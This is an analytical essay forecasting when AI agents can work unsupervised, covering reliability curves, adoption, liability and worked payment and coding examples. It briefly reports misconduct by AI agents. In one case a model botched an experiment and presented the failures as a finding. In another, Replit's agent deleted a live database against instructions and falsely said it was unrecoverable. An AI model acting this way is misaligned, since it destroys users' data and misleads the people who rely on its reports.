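The result for each question is the probability that four of its six answers, chosen at random, are all correct. One wrong answer lowers this probability to one-third, since only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave it out. The family's score is the product of the results for the four questions.

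If mistakes were spread at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster in particular questions. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. But 58% of the questions include a picture, so using the models only for text would reduce the error rate by perhaps a third or a little more. Cutting it a hundredfold, from 3% to 0.03%, would take two more of Karpathy's nines.

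These error rates are higher than people should expect on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. One person working with pen and paper got 91% of a sample of the questions right, a lower score than the best models achieved. Like Waymo's cars, an AI system can make fewer mistakes than people on average and still lose trust because some of its mistakes look absurd.

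Other models are much less consistent. Each of 12 representative models got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of the families, but the least consistent model got all 16 answers right in only 19%. The price of a fixed level of reliability may therefore have fallen less than the price of a fixed test score.

### Tests on real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A person would still have had to correct or redo the work on every task.

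Some of the mistakes would have been hard to catch from the write-up alone. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November Epoch tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

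A task can pass the threshold quickly, though. Epoch removed one basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Inside OpenAI, agents are improving fast but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares what happened when its researchers delegated tasks in March and October.

| Time the task would take a person | Agent finished without help, March 2026 | Agent finished without help, October 2026 |
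|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI points out that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

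The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks badly mislead people about work like this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the best models in September could complete benchmark tasks about 27 hours long with 80% reliability. By his calculation, those tasks were 133 times as long as the ones agents could complete with the same reliability inside OpenAI, which implies that the OpenAI tasks were about 12 minutes long.

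Naam's ratio is probably too high. He inferred the 27 hours from a general index of capability, while METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours only at 50% success. In October Todd thought about six hours at 80% was on track for the end of the year, which would still leave a 30-fold gap. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, he gets similar ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a company that chose its agents by benchmark alone would have badly overestimated how much it could leave to them.

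### Adoption and the "year of agents"

Far more people use AI than rely on it. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These figures cover all uses of AI, so the share that lets agents work alone must be smaller.

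Agents are most advanced in software, but much of their extra output doesn't reach users. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The two percentages can both be correct. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before. The release then takes 77% of the original time, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. The other 64% of the work is like the rest of a solar plant, which became the larger expense once panels were cheap.

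In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Many others called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy replied in October that it would be more like a decade of agents.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks Altman's forecast as missed. The first half of the forecast is too vague to score, since programmers did start using coding agents in 2025. The second half was at least a year early for most companies. Even at OpenAI, agents finished fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in March 2026. The only forecast the scorecard has marked as correct so far was about capability. It predicted that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.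 But the scorecard has settled only five forecasts, and it selects the most prominent ones, which are more likely to be wrong.

### Will safety slow agents down?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that powerful AI will spread over decades, because a new method first has to become a useful product, and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and train workers.

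"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a tool from the software company Epic that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators demand evidence from real use, which takes time to collect however capable the software is, as it did for self-driving cars.

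Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots on their own. This is a good objection to forecasts that date adoption from a hospital's decision to buy. It is weaker for agents that act alone, because a doctor who consults a chatbot privately still can't give it the power to prescribe.

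Another reply is that software can be copied instantly. Waymo has to buy and equip every car, while a company that trusts an agent can run a thousand more copies within minutes if it has the computing power. At OpenAI, agents' daily running time rose elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. But copying software also spreads its mistakes just as fast, as Waymo's recalls showed. Each business also has its own data, permissions and habits, so connecting an agent to them is somewhat like launching self-driving cars in a new city.

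People can also undo many of an agent's mistakes. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Nobody can undo a crash in which a self-driving car hits someone. But people can undo an agent's mistake only if they notice it in time, and some mistakes can't be undone at all, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger who then reads it.

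The clearest difference between AI agents and robotaxis is that agents sell even when they are only partly autonomous. An agent that finishes half of its tasks can save money if a person can quickly tell which half, while a robotaxi saves nothing until it can run without a driver. Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Revenue from supervised work can pay for progress towards unsupervised work, as sales for satellites and calculators paid for progress in solar panels. People may still supervise badly as agents improve, like the Google employees who fell asleep at the wheel.

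Finally, agents may help to test and connect other agents, which would speed up the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow. They can already do this when there is a clear standard to check against. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade answers against an answer key. A second model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. Deciding what to test is harder, as METR found when models designed its evaluations. Two models may also be prone to the same mistake, so that one approves it in the other's work.

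More output also requires more checking. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about dangerous work, but much office work isn't dangerous, as their critics point out. A single forecast for "AI agents" would have to average over both kinds of work.

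### Sorting the work by its errors

The same agent can be safe enough for one job and far too unreliable for another. Much depends on how harmful a mistake would be, whether anyone will notice it, and whether they can undo it. The ratings in the table are rough, and a bad mistake can do far more harm than a typical one.

| Work | Cost of a typical mistake | Will someone notice? | Can they undo it? |
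|---|---|---|---|
| Code and charts that a person reviews | low | usually, in tests or review | yes |
| Answering customers | low | when a customer complains | usually, with a refund |
| Buying and booking | moderate | usually, on the bill | often, for a fee |
| Changing live computer systems | high | usually soon | if there is a backup |
| Legal and financial research | high | often late | until someone relies on it |
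| Screening job applicants | high for the applicant | rarely | rarely |
| Prescribing medicine | very high | sometimes too late | often not |

A company can move some work up the table by making mistakes easier to undo or catch. Keeping backups makes changes to a database reversible, and a 24-hour delay on payments gives people time to catch a mistake. Robotaxi companies have fewer such options, because a car in traffic can't wait for approval before it brakes.

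### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Three companies may share responsibility for an agent: the developer of the AI model, the firm that built the agent, and the business that uses it. This makes liability harder to assign than it is for Waymo, which fills all three roles. The United States has no federal law that assigns this liability, so courts apply older rules to each kind of work.

The business that releases a product is responsible for any AI-written code in it that a person has reviewed, as it would be for an employee's code. Contracts with AI suppliers usually cap what the supplier must pay, often at about a year's fees. Ordinary insurance against software errors may cover the rest, unless the policy excludes AI.

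A business is also likely to be responsible for what its agent tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A business hardly needs insurance for a claim this small, but an agent could repeat the mistake with thousands of customers.

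A purchase made by an agent is usually binding. Electronic-contract laws in nearly every American state let software make a contract for its user, even if no person reviews it first. Banks normally have to refund most of an unauthorized payment, but it is unclear whether a payment counts as unauthorized if customers gave the agent their card details. The shop may also object, as Amazon did in November 2025 when it sued the AI company Perplexity for allegedly letting a shopping agent into customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission.

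Liability for damage to live systems depends mostly on the contract between the business and its supplier. Insurance against cyberattacks may not cover a database that an agent deletes by mistake, because the agent is not an attacker. After Lemkin's loss, Replit apologized and began to separate test databases from live ones.

Professionals stay responsible for research they sign. In 2023 a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer's malpractice insurance may cover a client's losses from such an error, but many policies exclude fines.

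Software that screens job applicants can expose its supplier, as well as the employer, to discrimination claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination case against Workday to continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. If that theory prevails, a supplier could face claims from applicants to thousands of companies at once. Some employers have insurance that covers discrimination claims, but it may not cover claims against the supplier.

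Medicine is the closest to driving, because the law generally requires a licensed person to prescribe. In January 2026 Utah made an exception and let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The programme resembles California's permit ladder. It covers about 190 common drugs, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could work alone. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for the AI.

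Elsewhere insurers have been cautious. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate policies for AI errors. These are hard to price because insurers have little claims data and each new model may behave differently from the last. Insurers also depend on losses being mostly independent, but one faulty update could cause the same loss at thousands of customers on the same day.

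The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. The directive also covers property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, which are the most common result of mistakes in office work.

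## How to forecast the deployment of an AI agent

A usable forecast names the task, the level of supervision, the scale and the place. "AI agents will handle payments by 2028" is too vague to score. A forecaster might instead predict that by the end of 2028, at least 100 American companies will let an agent send supplier payments of up to $5,000 without a person approving each one. The forecast should also specify whether one particular company has to succeed or any company will do. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of meeting a deadline, there is a 49% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8³).

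After defining the event, the forecaster has five questions to answer, each from different evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When can the agent do the task, and at what cost? | Trends in test results and prices, with error bars based on past forecasts |
| How often may it fail? | The saving from each task and the cost of a mistake |
| How long will it take to prove that it fails less often than that? | The number of trials needed, and how fast people can run and check them |
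| Who has to agree? | How long regulators, banks or insurers took over similar requests |
| What else has to change? | The company's record with earlier software |

An agent pays for itself only if

failure rate < saving per task ÷ cost of a failure.

Benchmarks help answer the first question but help little with the others. Many forecasters of self-driving cars went wrong by treating a good test drive as an answer to all five.

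### Combining the stages

The total time is the sum of the stages that happen one after another, but stages that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Six months of testing followed by four months of approval take ten months. If the company also spends seven of those months connecting the agent to its accounts, the total is still ten.

A forecaster who picks the median date for each condition and reports the latest of them will usually be too early. Suppose an agent needs a permit, an insurer and a working connection to the company's systems, and each has a 50% chance of being ready by June. If the three are independent, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5% (0.5³). For a 50% chance overall, each would need a 79% chance. In practice the conditions are often linked, since a more reliable agent is also easier to insure. If they always succeeded or failed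 together, the chance would be 50%, so the true figure is probably between 12.5% and 50%.

Adding up the ranges for independent stages gives too wide a range for the total. Suppose three stages follow one another, each with a middle estimate of six months and an 80% range of three to twelve. Adding the ends gives 9 to 36 months, but the stages are unlikely to all go well or all go badly. If the delays follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, the 80% range for the total is about 13 to 30 months. The middle estimate is about 20 months instead of 18, because a slow stage adds more time than a fast one saves.

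The company may also give up. If the chance of that is one in four, a 50% chance of finishing by some date, assuming the company keeps going, falls to 37.5%.

### How reliable is an agent with a 27-hour time horizon?

The 27-hour time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is for 50% success, and most unsupervised work needs far more. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to convert one into the other. Assume that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. The time horizon H is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

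p = 0.5^(t/H).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task the agent can do with a success rate of p is

t = H × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5).

For H = 27 hours, this gives about 23 minutes at 99% success and about 2 minutes at 99.9%.

To succeed on 99% of eight-hour tasks, an agent would need a time horizon of about 550 hours. That is 4.4 doublings away, or about 16 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A success rate of 99.9% would take about 28 months, since each extra nine of reliability adds 12 months at this pace. Ord calculated two years per nine, assuming the older doubling time of seven months.

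### Is the risk really equal?

Ord's model fitted METR's early data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. But the model usually overestimates the 80% horizon. Its assumption of equal risk makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found roughly a fifth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour, when the model predicts almost four.

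The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated in October don't fit the model either. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the model predicts they would finish about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long. They finished 35%. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, which may have raised the agents' success rate on long ones, but success clearly fell more slowly with length than the model predicts.

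Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how parts wear out:

p = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

The risk of failure stays constant throughout a task if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were all below 1, mostly around 0.6. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the new curve was better than his own. It gives agents higher success rates than his curve did on tasks longer than their time horizon, and lower rates on shorter tasks, which are the ones that matter for high reliability.

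METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic. On this curve, the longest task an agent can complete at success rate p is H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table applies all three curves to a 27-hour time horizon, with β chosen so that the 80% horizon on METR's curve is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| | Equal risk | METR's curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
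|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Longest task at 99.9% success | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Wait for 99% on 8-hour tasks | 16 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| Wait for 99.9% on 8-hour tasks | 28 months | 35 months | 50 months |

The curves give time horizons that are within a factor of about two of each other at an 80% success rate but differ 17-fold at 99%. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well but differed 20-fold at 99%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

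Failures on very easy tasks are part of the problem. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon, the headline measure, fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because the fitted curve became steeper without the occasional failures on short tasks. METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, partly because people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. If agents have such a ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, however long their 50% horizon becomes.

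### Falling risk or different tasks?

A falling k doesn't prove that agents get safer as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task never changes. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and the other half 5 hours. The agent's overall time horizon is then about 16 hours. If risk stayed constant over time, this would put its 99% horizon at 14 minutes. The mixture's 99% horizon is actually 8 minutes, which looks like falling risk, but it combines a horizon of 87 minutes on easy tasks with one of 4 minutes on hard tasks.

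A company that can tell the two kinds apart should measure the agent on the tasks it plans to delegate, rather than use either the 8-minute or the 14-minute figure.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a task's length is a difficulty score, like a chess player's rating, and risk does not build up minute by minute. The equal-risk model leads people to multiply success rates on short steps to predict success on a long task. Zhao tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The drop was larger for a second model. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

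When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a separate task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. These were small models doing artificial work, but the result suggests that companies can make agents more reliable by splitting long jobs at points where they can check the answer.

### Which inputs matter most

Errors in the time horizon change a forecast surprisingly little. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

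The doubling time matters more. ErnestScribbler found that analyzing the same tasks in different ways changed it by less than 10%, but changing the tasks has a larger effect. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. If progress returned to one doubling every seven months, reaching 99% success on eight-hour tasks would take about 30 months instead of 16, even with equal risk.

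AI may also improve at a different rate on real work than on benchmarks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports Naam's estimate that the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons has roughly tripled since June. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI's figures show rapid progress on delegated tasks, but it is a good reason not to apply the 3.6-month figure to every job.

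### Thirty thousand clean trials

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the same formula as for self-driving cars. One failure raises the total to about 47,000. Unlike a car company, it can repeat the trials whenever the developer releases a new model, because a hundred copies of the agent can finish 30,000 in about a day if each trial takes five minutes.

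Checking the results may take much longer. If a person needs two minutes for each trial, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The test is fast only if software can check the results, for instance by comparing the agent's payments with past payments that clerks made correctly.

The trials must also use different tasks. According to Zhao, when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. Running 3,000 tasks ten times each therefore provides little more evidence than running them once, and 3,000 trials without a failure show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

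The test tasks also have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real invoices are unusual, perhaps because a supplier has just changed banks, and the agent gets 2% of those wrong. It will then make at least one mistake in every 5,000 payments on average, which is twice the limit. But it could still pass a test of ordinary invoices without an error. Old invoices are a poor guide to fraud too, because criminals will look for whatever fools the agent.

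### An agent that writes code

A hypothetical mid-sized American insurer wants an agent to write at least half of its bug fixes, starting in December 2026. Automated tests and a human reviewer check each fix before release. All costs and durations in this example are invented.

A typical bug takes a programmer three hours to fix, which costs $300 at $100 an hour. Each attempt by the agent costs $30, plus $50 for review. If the agent fails, the company has wasted $80 and the programmer must fix the bug from scratch. So the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 27% of the time (80 ÷ 300). At OpenAI, agents first exceeded that success rate on tasks of about this length between March and October.

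An unsupervised agent would be much further off. Faisal reports Naam's adjusted estimate that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes.

The agent's capability is largely settled, so the forecast covers the remaining stages. A trial on old bugs should take one month. Security approval should then take two months and connecting the agent to the company's code three, with both starting at the same time. Expanding its use should take another four months. Each figure is a middle estimate with an 80% range from half to double. Combined, the stages should take about 9 months, with an 80% range of 6 to 14.

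If reviewers accept fewer than 27% of the fixes in the trial, the project should wait for a better model. A growing queue of fixes awaiting review would also be a bad sign. If it doubled the time needed to expand, the total time would rise to about 13 months. Getting security approval in advance would save only about two weeks, because connecting the agent usually takes longer than getting approval.

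### An agent that makes payments

Now suppose a company with 10,000 supplier payments a month wants an agent to send those of up to $5,000 without human approval. These figures are also invented. Each payment takes a clerk five minutes, so the agent saves about $4 per payment. A wrong payment costs $2,000 on average after recoveries. The break-even failure rate is therefore 1 in 500, but the company wants mistakes to use up no more than 5% of the savings, so the highest rate it will accept is 1 in 10,000.

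METR's time horizon is a poor starting point because it comes mostly from software tasks, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If payments were like those software tasks, an agent would reach 99.99% success on a five-minute job in about 16 months, assuming the risk of failure is constant during the job, or 47 months, assuming it falls as the job goes on (k = 0.6). If fixed rules that check account numbers and amounts caught three-quarters of the wrong payments, those times would fall to about 9 and 35 months. The forecast uses 18 months, roughly the middle of that range.

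| Stage | Middle estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable enough | 18 months | 9–36 |
| Connecting it to the accounts (at the same time) | 6 months | 3–12 |
| Trial in which clerks still approve each payment | 4 months | 2–8 |
| Agreement from the bank, auditor and insurer | 6 months | 3–12 |
| Total | 30 months | 19–50 |

If the company doesn't give up, the middle estimate is June 2029, and the range is July 2028 to early 2031.

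A good test of agents on financial tasks would change this forecast more than anything else. If agents' time horizon on payments turned out to be a tenth of METR's figure, the reliability stage would take 12 months longer. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the total would be nearly four years. One wrong payment during the trial would add about two months, because the company would need another 17,000 payments without an error. The last stage could be shorter if a bank promised to refund the agent's mistakes or an insurer covered them, but connecting the agent faster would hardly change the forecast.

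The company could also begin with a narrower task, as Waymo did in the suburbs of Phoenix. Suppose it chooses repeat bills from known suppliers, which take a clerk one minute, so automating each payment saves only about 80 cents. Suppose also that a wrong payment costs $400 on average instead of $2,000, because a known supplier is more likely to return the money. The limit on wrong payments is then still 1 in 10,000. If the company's fixed rules catch 99% of the wrong payments, the agent has to be only 99% reliable on one-minute tasks. Even on the Weibull curve, today's agents can reach that if payments are like METR's tasks. The other stages would take about 17 months if done one after another.

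### Solar in 2010

In 2010 the IEA projected that the world would have 294 GW of solar panels by 2030. A forecaster using this procedure would have found most of the stages already complete. Panels had worked for half a century, laboratories could test them, and most permits covered one project at a time. Solar supplied only 0.15% of the world's electricity, so it strained few grids.

That left cost and demand. Solar capacity had grown from a little over 1 GW in 2000 to about 40 GW, or roughly five doublings in ten years. Reaching 294 GW would take another 2.9 doublings, which would happen by 2016 at the same pace and by 2022 at half the pace. The IEA's date implied that each doubling would take seven years instead of two. By Wright's law, with a learning rate of 20%, panel prices would fall from about $2 to $1.05 per watt over those 2.9 doublings, which would attract more buyers. The world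 passed 294 GW in 2016, as it would if the earlier pace continued.

This success is less impressive than it looks. Nobody in 2010 could know that China would create a home market when European subsidies shrank. Solar is also an easy backtest because its growth continued. In the mid-1970s, the IAEA expected rapid growth in nuclear power and was wrong by a factor of ten. The procedure would have raised more doubts about nuclear power because its plants are large and complex and its safety rules are strict, but those doubts are easy to weigh correctly in hindsight.

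Even careful backtests can use some hindsight. Lafond and colleagues, for example, tested Wright's law using the actual figures for later production. The calculation above avoids this problem for solar's price because it estimates what panels would cost when the world reached 294 GW, regardless of when that happened.

### Robotaxis in 2016

For self-driving cars, the event to forecast can be the one Christiano bet on in early 2016, that people would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023. Kalra and Paddock describe the evidence available that year. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. California still required a trained driver behind the wheel.

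Google's cars averaged one disengagement every 1,244 miles. If one in ten of these would otherwise have injured someone, the cars would have to improve about a hundredfold to match human drivers, who have one reported injury every 1.3 million miles. That would take 6.7 years if their reliability doubled every year. Proving that they matched human drivers on injuries would need about 4 million miles without an injury, or a year and a half if each of the 55 cars drove 50,000 miles a year. We can allow three more years for opening in ten cities and assume that permission would come in time, since some states had few rules.

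With the same half-to-double ranges as before, the total is about 12 years, which points to early 2028. The chance of success by July 2023 is a little under 10%. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026.

But the result depends heavily on two guesses. If only one disengagement in a hundred was dangerous, or if reliability doubled every six months, the chance rises to about 30%. If both were true, it rises to nearly 60%, Christiano's estimate at the time. Google's next annual figure showed a fourfold improvement, which would have supported the faster doubling. Anyone who assumes one in ten and a yearly doubling today has the benefit of hindsight.

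The estimates for the individual stages were less accurate than the estimate for the total. The first two stages implied a wait of eight years, but Waymo opened its first public driverless service less than five years after the bet. Expanding to ten cities then took more than five years instead of the estimated three. The total was fairly close partly because these errors cancelled out.
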